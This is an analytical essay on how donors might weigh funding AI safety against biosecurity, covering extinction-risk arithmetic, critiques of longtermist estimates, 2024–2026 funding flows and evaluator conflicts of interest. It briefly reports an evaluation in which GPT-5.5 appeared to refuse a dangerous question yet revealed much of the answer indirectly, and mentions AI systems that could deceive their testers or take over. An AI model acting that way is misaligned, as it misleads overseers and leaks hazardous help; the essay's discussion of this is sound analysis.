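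A funder can care only about living people and still rank extinction risk above global health, provided that grants to reduce extinction risk are effective enough. Such a funder would treat extinction as 100 times worse than a pandemic that kills 1 percent of people. If future generations also count, extinction would be more than 100 million times worse than that pandemic on Bostrom's assumptions.

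### A case for government spending

Governments pay far more than $5,500 to save a life. Shulman and Thornley use the US government's methods to argue, without appealing to distant generations, that it should spend much more on catastrophic risks. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to put the chance of one at 17 percent over a century, or about 1.85 percent over a decade. That gives the average American about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

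Shulman and Thornley propose prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research, among other measures. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans would be about

0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million people × $7 million ÷ 1.07^10 = $650 billion.

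The fraction 5/9 is the share of the world's people who would die. The $7 million is the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses for preventing one death. The last term discounts the benefit by 7 percent a year for ten years. Shulman and Thornley, who round slightly differently, get $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. With assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

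The 0.1-point reduction is a judgement, but a modest one, since it is about a twentieth of the estimated risk. But if Ord's estimates were ten times too high, the same measures would have to remove more than half of the risk to achieve it. The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on such estimates. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering their yearly chance from 1 to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

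A measure can pass the government's test and still cost more per life saved than malaria nets. Cutting the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million people worldwide in expectation, so the $400 billion package would cost up to $80,000 per life. Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate, a cut of 0.5 points, lowers that to $16,000, still about three times the cost of saving a life with nets. A private donor who counts only living people would need to pick out the best parts of the package. The overall result is little help in choosing them, because about $300 billion of the $320 billion in itemised costs is for pandemics and only $10 billion is for AI.

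Shulman and Thornley advise governments against basing policy on Bostrom's reasoning, because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would reject that. They also think the extra spending would achieve little, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and further measures would partly reduce the same risk. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of starting an outbreak, and an outbreak has a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation, so the overall risk is 1 percent. Safer research that halved the chance of an outbreak would remove half a percentage point. Monitoring that then halved the chance of an outbreak ending civilisation would remove only another quarter of a percentage point.

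Refuges, in which a few people could survive and rebuild, are an exception, because they would save few of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund them based on how much citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. At $5 a year per American, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

### If the danger never goes away

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that people who think extinction is likely this century should expect humanity's future to be short, so protecting it is less valuable.

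His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, assigns every century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 percent per century, but 999 centuries if it is 0.1 percent.

A grant that prevents extinction this century leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, surviving this one is worth five centuries of life on average, including this one. Lowering this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, is worth 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century. If the risk were 2 percent per century, survival would be worth 50 centuries, but lowering this century's risk by a tenth would remove only 0.2 percentage points, so the gain would again be a tenth of a century.

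The table applies this model to the $10 million grant that lowers extinction risk by one in a million. Every row except the first assumes that each century has 10 billion people, who each live 100 years.

| Who counts | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8,000 | $1,250 |
| All generations, 20% risk per century | 50,000 | $200 |
| All generations, 1% risk per century | 1 million | $10 |
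| All generations, 0.1% risk per century | 10 million | $1 |

At a continuing risk of 20 percent, the grant is only about six times as valuable when every future generation counts as when only people alive now count, so future generations still matter but no longer outweigh every other consideration.

The future would be worth more if later centuries were better or more populous than this one. If a century's value grew in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth would be worth half a century of present life. If it grew with the square of that number, the same cut would be worth 4.5 centuries. In the simplest model, even an institution that lowered the risk by a tenth in every future century would add only about five-ninths of a century.

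### Confusing cumulative with per-century risk

Bostrom's calculation gives a much larger answer because it treats survival for a billion years as a single event. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that humanity would have to survive each of 10 million centuries. Even a one in 100 million chance of doing so would require a risk per century below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20 percent. At 20 percent, humanity would have about one chance in 5 billion of lasting 100 centuries. A donor can lower the risk in this century, and perhaps in the next few, but has little influence over the millions that follow.

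The mistake can make biosecurity look far cheaper than it is. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would lower biological extinction risk by 1 percent. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. With their estimate, given above, of a 0.014 percent risk per century, the programme would save a year of life for about $18. But if other dangers keep the total risk at 20 percent per century, humanity can expect five more centuries instead of 10,000. The cost per year of life then rises 2,000-fold to about $36,000, far above the $100 that Thorstad uses as a rough benchmark for global health.

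The correction applies only to the benefit of preventing extinction. Such a programme could benefit living people mostly by stopping smaller pandemics, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation leaves out.

Thorstad also objects to assuming a large future population. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, and fewer than two in many countries. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the average settled at 1.66, at most 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. Extinction would then prevent three or four times as many lives as it ended, far fewer than Bostrom's 10^16. Projections over many centuries are unreliable, but the argument shows that a planet's capacity to support people is poor evidence that those people will exist.

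### The "time of perils" reply

Many people who fear extinction this century believe that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, after which the risk will fall to a very low level. (Clancy used the same phrase for a period of pandemic danger, regardless of how that period ended.) If they are right, anyone who helps humanity through this period secures a long future.

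If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, lowering this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V,

where V is the expected value of the safe future that follows. The first term is small. The second depends on humanity surviving the remaining N − 1 dangerous centuries. The table shows what a one-tenth cut in a 20 percent risk would be worth, in centuries of human life.

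| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |

The reply therefore requires both a short period of danger and a very low risk afterwards. *High risk, low reward* examines several reasons to expect this. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity would grow wiser. For example, nations might unite and consider everyone's interests, not only those of their own citizens. Thorstad replies that a country with 5 percent of the world's people would then have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction, much less than the argument needs.

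Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument for the time of perils. As in Jones's model, people value survival more as they grow richer, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils but has two main doubts. In Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the dangers that most worry Ord come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although safety is a public good that they tend to neglect.

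Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000 over a century, compared with one in six from all causes. A hostile AI system or a deliberately spread disease might also reach a nearby colony.

Thorstad does not address the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting one system in charge of preventing catastrophes. This is a serious gap, because some people expect the danger to be brief for this reason. If they are right, preventing an engineered pandemic before AI ends the danger would protect the same long future as making the AI safe.

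A critic's essay, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, replies that ruling out very long survival would be overconfident. A modest chance of it is enough to change the result. If a funder gives a 10 percent chance to the most favourable case in the table, worth 160 centuries, and a 90 percent chance to a permanent risk of 20 percent, the expected value is still about 16 centuries. Thorstad's models show that a long future isn't guaranteed, but a funder would need to be very confident that the danger is permanent to dismiss the possibility.

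### What changes between AI and engineered pathogens

Extinction would prevent the same future lives whatever caused it, so the value placed on those lives changes the ranking of two risks only if a catastrophe from one is more likely to cause extinction. The table extends the earlier comparison, based on the 2022 tournament, of equal proportional cuts in AI risk and pathogen risk. It shows the ratio of lives saved by the AI cut to lives saved by the pathogen cut, assuming that a catastrophe short of extinction kills 800 million people, the minimum in the tournament's definition.

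| Who counts | Superforecasters | Experts in each field |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 6 | 3 |
| All generations, 20% risk per century | 18 | 3 |
| All generations, very long future | 38 | 3 |

AI's lead depends heavily on how much future generations count when it is calculated from the superforecasters' figures, but hardly at all when it is calculated from the experts' figures. Disagreement about whether a pandemic could leave humanity unable to recover can therefore matter as much to the ranking as disagreement about future generations. Neither set of figures includes the cost of the cuts.

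### Small chances of enormous gains

When a funder averages over possible futures, an unlikely future with an enormous population can decide the result. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing Bostrom's 10^16 lives. The gamble is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, so a donor who always follows expected value must take it, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and some, including Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith, argue against giving such small chances so much weight.

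The estimates of AI risk are too high to dismiss with this objection. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.05 percent per decade. That is lower than an American's chance of dying in a car accident, which is high enough that people wear seat belts. Their 0.01 percent estimate for engineered pathogens is closer to the range where the objection matters, though the risk of smaller pandemics would justify much of the same work.

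A single grant changes these risks far less. But if a $10 million grant lowers the risk by one in a million, 1,000 equally effective grants would lower it by about one in 1,000. It makes more sense to judge the whole programme, because a funder who ignored every chance below one in 100,000 would approve the programme but reject each grant in it.

The objection is strongest when a grant does little for people alive now relative to its cost. If $10 million lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion, it would save eight living people in expectation, at $1.25 million each. On Bostrom's assumptions it would save 10 million lives at $1 each, so the case for it would depend almost entirely on the remote future.

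Berger put the remaining risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact at about one in 100,000 over a century. Even if such an impact would kill everyone, removing the risk would save only 80,000 living people in expectation. Malaria nets could save that many for about $440 million. A donor who would pay more than that for protection from asteroids must either think nets achieve less than this or have some confidence in the distant future.

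## What is already spent on each cause, and what would another dollar buy?

If returns are roughly logarithmic, the next dollar does less good as other donors spend more. Donors have increased their spending on AI safety and biosecurity very quickly since 2024. The table combines the yearly totals in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) with the largest new sums from AI companies' shareholders.

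| Source of money | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Status of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Expected commitments for the year |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million | Commitments by September |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | – | – | Over $130 million | Grants close to final |
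| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | – | – | $74 billion | Shares, with no timetable for grants |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and company match | – | – | About $70 billion | Estimate, mostly locked until 2027 |
| Anthropic's founders | – | – | $112 billion | Revocable pledge |

In each of the three years, Coefficient Giving has committed between five and seven times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity. The AI figures cover technical research, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for a field). Its funding for technical research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). An informal estimate puts other philanthropists' giving to AI safety at about $400 million in 2026.

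Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors from about 2023, put philanthropic spending on preventing nuclear war at roughly $30 million a year after the MacArthur Foundation withdrew from the field. In 2014 Berger gave nuclear weapons a lower priority partly because the field was more crowded. If the $30 million figure is still roughly right, philanthropists now spend much less on preventing nuclear war than on either AI or biosecurity, although governments do most of the work on arms control.

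### Which money should count?

Coefficient Giving's totals are commitments, which grantees may spend over several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, is due to receive $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. A donor who compares these commitments with another field's yearly spending will overestimate how well funded AI safety is.

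The OpenAI Foundation's largest announcements include a good deal of ordinary medical research. Taylor expected the foundation to invest at least $1 billion within a year, but across all four of its programmes. Mahajan and Trefethen announced more than $125 million of that for health datasets, which do little to prevent a catastrophe. The AI resilience programme is more relevant. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. If each area received an equal share of the $130 million, biosecurity and model safety together would receive about $65 million. The foundation also promises $25 billion for resilience and medical research, but gives no dates beyond "in the years ahead".

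Gifts of a company's own products are harder to value. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that OpenAI's $1 billion consists of subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, training and technical support. If a company charges $100 for computing that costs it $40 to provide, a gift priced at $1 billion costs it $400 million. Such a gift may also win future customers. It could still protect water utilities and hospitals from attack, but a donor shouldn't count it as $1 billion of work on preventing loss of control over AI.

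AI companies also do safety research themselves. Zaremba describes their investment in model safety as substantial but gives no figure, and the companies do not seem to publish totals. If they spent, for example, $1 billion a year on the same questions as the nonprofits, which received about $1.6 billion in 2026, the next dollar would be worth about 40 percent less under the logarithmic rule than if only the nonprofits' funding were counted.

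Counting government spending could reverse which cause receives more money. Posner put American spending against bioterrorism at about $2 billion a year in 2004. With that sum added to Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026, biosecurity would receive about twice as much as AI safety, instead of a seventh as much. But much public biodefence spending is for attacks too small to cause a global catastrophe. If only 5 percent of the $2 billion helped against a worldwide engineered pandemic, AI safety would still receive about four times as much as biosecurity.

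Some new public money serves both causes. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* describes an independent nonprofit that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines. The British government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are each adding £100 million in credits for their models. The lab can use the credits only to run those models, not to pay for wages or laboratory supplies.

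### Money from Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. Canelakes (2026) explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the Public Benefit Fund already holds its 846.8 million shares, but Anthropic hasn't said when the fund will begin making grants. About half of Anthropic's staff have joined the company's donation programme, and Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Money in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for making grants, could take longer.

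The seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares, but the pledges are not legally binding, according to Anthropic's prospectus. Some founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell most of their shares.

Nobody yet knows how much of the money will go to catastrophic risks. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that charities working on global health and animal welfare are also preparing for it. If a tenth of the Public Benefit Fund and the employees' money went to AI safety over ten years, it would add about $1.4 billion a year, almost as much as philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2026. That would nearly halve the value of a further dollar.

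A donor with money available now therefore has a reason to spend it before the new money arrives. Coefficient Giving adds that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. But it is risky for organisations to expand in expectation of future donations. Some charities were counting on grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022.

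### What could another grant buy?

Andrew Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving has a plan with four parts: protective equipment, buildings that limit infection, early detection and rapid medical countermeasures. Donors can also fund the screening of DNA orders. In AI safety, they can fund alignment research (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), evaluation of models, policy work or computing power. The table compares these projects using rough judgements.

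| Project | Feedback on whether it works | Room for more money | Main limit | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early detection | Fast | Medium, large for a national system | Supplies and staff | Complacency, false alarms |
| Protective equipment | Fast | Large | Manufacturing and storage | Little risk |
| Clean indoor air | Moderate | Very large | Installation | Little risk |
| DNA screening | Fast | Small | Laws and company cooperation | Orders move to companies that don't screen |
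| Countermeasures | Slow | Very large | Trials and approval | Hazardous laboratory work |
| Alignment research | Fast on today's models, unknown for later ones | Medium, growing | Experienced researchers | More saleable AI |
| Evaluation | Fast for faults, poor for safety | Medium | Staff and access to models | False reassurance |
| AI policy | Slow | Medium | People with political experience | Political backlash |
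| Computing power | Depends on the research | Very large | Research that can use it | Faster AI progress |

Biosecurity projects usually give clearer feedback. SecureBio, an American nonprofit, looks for new pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without choosing in advance which germs to look for. It aims to cut the time from collecting a sample to having a usable result from fourteen days to three, and it is easy to check whether it has done so. If infections in an outbreak double every four days, a warning eleven days earlier means responders face about a seventh as many cases. The warning helps only if health authorities act on it, and testing the laboratory can't show whether they would.

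In AI safety, evaluators can find specific faults quickly. SecureBio's AI division found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then revealed much of the answer by discussing a related problem. A company can fix a fault like that. It is much harder to learn whether an alignment method that works on today's models would work on a system able to deceive its testers, because nobody can test this until such a system exists.

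### Money, staff and time

Spending on equipment can grow without a large increase in specialist staff. If a reusable respirator costs $20, supplying 50 million essential workers would cost $1 billion. SecureBio could also process more samples with the equipment it already has. Its laboratory can handle more than 80 a week, but SecureBio says it has been running well below that level because sequencing supplies are expensive.

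Coefficient Giving's experience in 2026 suggests that there were still good biosecurity projects to fund, but that finding them took effort. When it invited proposals that spring, it expected to give more than $100 million to biosecurity during the year, and by September it had passed $150 million. It had also noticed that people with exciting ideas were often too slow to ask for funding.

AI safety organisations can now use much larger grants than they could a few years ago, partly because better AI models have made safety experiments easier. Coefficient Giving's largest such grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, exceeds the total it gave for technical AI safety research in 2025. It spread that total over more than 200 grants, averaging less than $800,000. According to Coefficient Giving, the field used to lack useful research directions, but by early 2025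 its main shortages were money and talent.

Since then, a shortage of people seems to have become the tighter constraint. Coefficient Giving says its own staff's time is the main limit on its impact, and thinks there are more promising projects than people to run them. Grantmakers and researchers can also earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at the largest AI companies. Suppose a field employs 1,000 researchers at $300,000 each. If another $100 million attracts nobody new, it raises their pay by a third and buys no additional research.

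Training can relieve the shortage. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student project that grew into MATS, a research training programme. MATS began with five fellows and now accepts around 100 at a time, and it reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety. However, it accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and many of the people it chose might have entered the field anyway. If half would have, the programme's true contribution is half its graduate count.

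A donor who only waits for applications may miss the best grants. Coefficient Giving has found that many of its most valuable grants went to organisations that its staff had helped to create, often by recruiting a founder. This work takes much more staff time per dollar at the start. Adding grant money without staff to do this work may therefore do little good, while paying someone to find a founder may do a great deal.

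Buying computing power is the easiest way to spend very large sums on AI safety without hiring many people. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that computing accounts for most of AI companies' expenses, so independent researchers would need a great deal of money to run experiments on a similar scale. An informal estimate from 2026 is that computing power could absorb tens of billions of dollars once AI systems do much of the research, with each dollar doing roughly a quarter as much good as it does now. The person who made the estimate called it unstable, partly because chips may not be for sale then.

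### What cost-effectiveness estimates depend on

Several researchers have tried to work out how much good money does against catastrophic risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, concluded that preventing human extinction can be more cost-effective than preventing smaller biological disasters. Their estimate of $18 per year of life comes from the formula

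cost per year of life = cost of the programme ÷ (extinction risk × share of risk removed × years of life at stake).

The table changes one of their inputs at a time.

| Change | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| None | $18 |
| Extinction risk is 2 percent (the 2008 Oxford conference's estimate) instead of 0.014 percent | $0.13 |
| The programme removes 0.1 percent of the risk instead of 1 percent | $180 |
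| Only the 8 billion people alive now count, with 40 years left each | About $560,000 |

The length of the future affects the cost estimate by far the most. Leaving out future generations multiplies the cost by about 31,000, while the two estimates of the risk differ by a factor of about 140. The cost estimate is also an average over a $250 billion programme, so it is a poor guide to what the next $10 million would buy, since that money could go to the cheapest measure first.

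Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model to test whether maximising expected value requires putting existential risk first. Users choose how likely a project is to help, do harm or have no effect. The software then simulates many possible outcomes and calculates the healthy years of life gained per $1,000. Some of the model's figures for existential risk were little more than placeholders. One early user found that projects to improve the lives of chickens scored better than work on AI or biological risk.

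Another user observed that the expected value of reducing existential risk in the model depends largely on how long humanity lasts and how quickly it spreads through space. The chance of doing harm can matter just as much if it is close to the chance of doing good. Suppose a $10 million project has a 2 percent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in 10,000, a 1 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, and otherwise no effect. On average, it lowers the risk by one in a million. If the chances of helping and harming were both 1.5 percent, the project would be worth nothing on average, however long the future lasts.

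In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates that spending a total of at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk is worthwhile, as reported in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025). For the United States, that would be about $300 billion a year.

The earlier rule that the best budget is E = a × P × L can produce such a large figure. If AI has a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone each year, and each American life is valued at $7 million, the expected loss is $7,000 per American a year. If 1 percent more spending cuts the risk by 0.1 percent, a is 0.1 and the best budget is $700 per person, or about $240 billion. If it cuts the risk by only 0.01 percent, the best budget falls to $24 billion.

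The superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 0.005 percent a year, which reduces the two budgets to $12 billion and $1.2 billion. So current philanthropic spending of about $1.6 billion could be roughly right, but only if the risk is low and money does very little to reduce it. The weakest input is a, because hardly anyone has measured how the risk responds to spending, whereas forecasters have at least tried to estimate the risk itself.

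*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches an even larger figure. It compares a world with risky AI to one in which people pay a fixed share of their consumption every year to make AI completely safe. Even if the probability of disaster is about 1 percent, society should be willing to pay at least 10 percent of its consumption. Because this is the value of removing the whole risk, it is an upper limit on a sensible budget. It would not justify spending $1 trillion on research that removed only a hundredth of the risk.

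Another informal estimate, from 2026, comes closest to measuring what an extra donation would achieve. It assumes that an extra $1 billion for AI safety nonprofits would lower the chance of an AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points. If a takeover killed everyone, the money would save an expected 12 million of the people alive today, at about $83 each. Even if the true reduction in risk were 66 times smaller, the cost per life saved would be about the same as for malaria nets, at $5,500.

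But the result depends on how likely a takeover is. If the total risk were 10 percent, $1 billion would remove 1.5 percent of it, or 0.15 percentage points. Under the logarithmic rule, doubling the nonprofits' money would then remove about 2 percent of the risk, which doesn't seem unreasonable. If the superforecasters' 0.38 percent were the whole risk, the same $1 billion would have to remove about 40 percent of it. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration put the chance of any AI-caused existential catastrophe at only 0.12 percent, which is less than the assumed reduction of 0.15 points. A low estimate of the total risk therefore requires a smaller estimate of the benefit.

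These estimates can't show whether AI safety or biosecurity is the better buy. On Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures, $1 billion lowers extinction risk by less than a millionth of a percentage point, while the informal AI estimate puts the reduction in risk at about 270,000 times as much. If the total chance of AI takeover is 10 percent, the AI estimate assumes that the danger is about 700 times as large and that each dollar removes about 375 times as large a share of it. The two estimates use different methods, and both factors rest mainly on judgement.

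### The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio

In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million for its detection work. The money will pay for faster results, more sequencing, nasal swabs in three more cities and tests of whether an attacker could evade the system. SecureBio expects most of the speed gains to come from better transport, automation and data processing, which need no new scientific discoveries. It says that protecting a whole country would take much more money, and that the grant will help other funders see what such a system would cost.

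The grant could be good value. At $5,500 a life, $17.2 million spent on malaria nets would save about 3,100 people. In the earlier example, where engineered pandemics cause 100,000 expected deaths a year, a detection system would have to prevent about 3 percent of those deaths in one year of operation to match that. A pilot in a few cities might not achieve this, but the grant would be much better value if the pilot persuaded a government to build a national system.

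Better outbreak detection could lead to risk compensation, which means taking more risk because protection has improved. For example, an AI company might relax the safeguards on its models if it thought somebody else would catch an outbreak early. If better detection prevented a tenth of the deaths from engineered epidemics, but weaker safeguards made such epidemics 11 percent more likely, the benefit would disappear, since 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1.

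A small loss of protection could cause that increase. Experts in the 2025 forecasting study expected model safeguards and DNA screening to cut the yearly risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. If they are right, losing about a twentieth of that reduction would raise the remaining risk by 11 percent.

SecureBio staff accept that risk compensation could occur but expect it to be small, because companies protect their models mainly because of reputation, legal liability and conscience. This is a good reply for the present grant. An AI company would bear only a small part of the harm from a pandemic, so the prospect of a smaller one gives it little extra reason to relax its safeguards, and it would still be blamed if its model had helped the attacker. The staff also point out that anyone who feared risk compensation more than the pandemic itself would have to favour making the world less safe to frighten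 companies into action.

They are more concerned that OpenAI could cite its foundation's support for biosecurity when legislators ask for stricter rules, and so avoid costlier measures that would reduce the risk more. Better detection would not make up for weaker rules if the stricter ones would have prevented many attacks. A donor can't control what a company says about a grant, but the recipient can publicly contradict the company.

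### Who pays the evaluators?

SecureBio also evaluates OpenAI's models for biological risk, which creates a conflict of interest. The foundation holds a stake in OpenAI, and the two have almost identical boards. SecureBio's evaluators might therefore soften their criticism to help their colleagues win the foundation's next grant.

SecureBio tries to prevent this by giving its detection and AI divisions separate leaders and budgets. Only the detection division may spend the grant, and the foundation cannot restrict what anyone at SecureBio publishes. The best evidence that the separation works is from April 2026, when the AI division published its criticism of GPT-5.5 while the foundation was still deciding on the grant. That makes direct pressure look unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a gradual drift towards kinder judgements over several years, which SecureBio staff consider the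 more realistic danger.

OpenAI also paid for the GPT-5.5 evaluation, as AI companies commonly do. This is a closer financial tie than the grant, because the evaluators receive the money themselves. A philanthropic donor could weaken the tie by paying for evaluations in advance, so that the company has no say in whether the evaluators are hired again.

METR, which measures what AI systems can do, refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, and that several other safety groups have no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees. METR's rule protects its independence but leaves it with fewer donors, so a dollar from someone with no ties to an AI company may be worth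 more to METR than to groups that can accept money from AI companies.

Shareholders' interests could also influence which kinds of work receive money. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, and has noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to groups that review its safety. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A rejected applicant's complaint is weak evidence of bias, since a funder may think a campaign for a pause will fail. But people who work at AI companies presumably consider their work acceptable, so their donations are unlikely to favour efforts to restrain AI development.

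Coefficient Giving also has ties to the AI industry. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and KSL reports that he and Cari Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. This removes a private motive, though the nonprofit still has more to give away when Anthropic's shares rise. Coefficient Giving has urged other donors to enter AI safety and correct its blind spots. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in its article about Anthropic's money.

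*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) also points out that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the stock-market value of AI companies. Between the end of its first day of trading and 23 November, Anthropic's share price fell from $97.17 to $87.64. The Public Benefit Fund lost about $8 billion in value, eight times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in all of 2026. A serious AI accident could cause a much larger fall and reduce the money for oversight when people needed it most. Foundations can limit this danger by selling some of their shares early and giving evaluators several years' funding in advance.

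## How should a budget be divided between biosecurity and AI safety?

A funder who ranks AI safety above biosecurity may still have reason to fund both. Each grant lowers the value of the next one in the same field, so eventually another dollar does more good in the other field. A large budget does the most good when the last dollar given to each cause achieves the same amount, which economists call equalising marginal returns.

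### A worked split

The figures in this example are illustrative. A funder has $1,000 million for the year, while other donors give $400 million to AI safety and $200 million to biosecurity. Returns are logarithmic, so the good done by another dollar is a cause's weight (its scale times its tractability) divided by its total funding. AI safety has three times the weight of biosecurity. The last dollars do equal good when

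3 ÷ total for AI safety = 1 ÷ total for biosecurity.

AI safety's total must therefore be three times biosecurity's. The donors have $1,600 million altogether, so AI safety gets $1,200 million and biosecurity gets $400 million. The other donors cover part of each total, and the funder pays the remaining $800 million for AI safety and $200 million for biosecurity.

The funder's first dollar does 1.5 times as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity (3 ÷ 400 against 1 ÷ 200), and each further dollar does more good in AI safety until the field has received another $200 million. A donor with only $10 million should therefore give all of it to AI safety.

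| Weight of AI safety to biosecurity | To AI safety | To biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | $1,000 million | Nothing |
| 6 to 1 | $971 million | $29 million |
| 3 to 1 | $800 million | $200 million |
| 1 to 1 | $400 million | $600 million |

At a ratio of 9 to 1 in favour of AI safety, the ideal total for biosecurity is $160 million, which is less than other donors already give. The funder can't redirect those donors' money, so AI safety gets its whole budget. The same is true at any ratio above 7 to 1. At 1 to 1, biosecurity gets more of the budget than AI safety because it receives less from other donors.

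The middle rows match forecasts from the 2022 tournament. If only people alive now count, and money cuts both risks by the same proportion, the experts' figures give a ratio of about 3 and the superforecasters' figures give about 6. The experts' ratio would fall to 1 if biosecurity money cut its risk by three times as large a proportion as AI safety money did.

A moderate split also limits the loss if the funder is wrong about the ratio. An 800 to 200 split achieves 94 percent of what the best split would if the true ratio is 9 to 1, and 86 percent if it is 1 to 1. Giving everything to AI safety would achieve only 60 percent in that second case.

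This split assumes logarithmic returns. With the square-root returns that Cotton-Barratt reported for young fields, the ideal totals are proportional to the squares of the weights. Weights of 3 to 1 then give totals of 9 to 1, and the funder's whole budget goes to AI safety. The split also depends on how much other donors give. Under logarithmic returns, if they raised their giving to AI safety from $400 million to $1,000 million, the funder should move $150 million to biosecurity.

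### How the two risks affect each other

The example treats the risks as separate, but AI may make a biological attack easier. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* describes bioweapons as the most worrying kind of weapon that AI could help people create. It cites a 2023 survey in which 73 percent of the AI researchers who answered the question were substantially or extremely concerned about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. The survey did not measure how likely this is, and the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no clear benefit for beginners.

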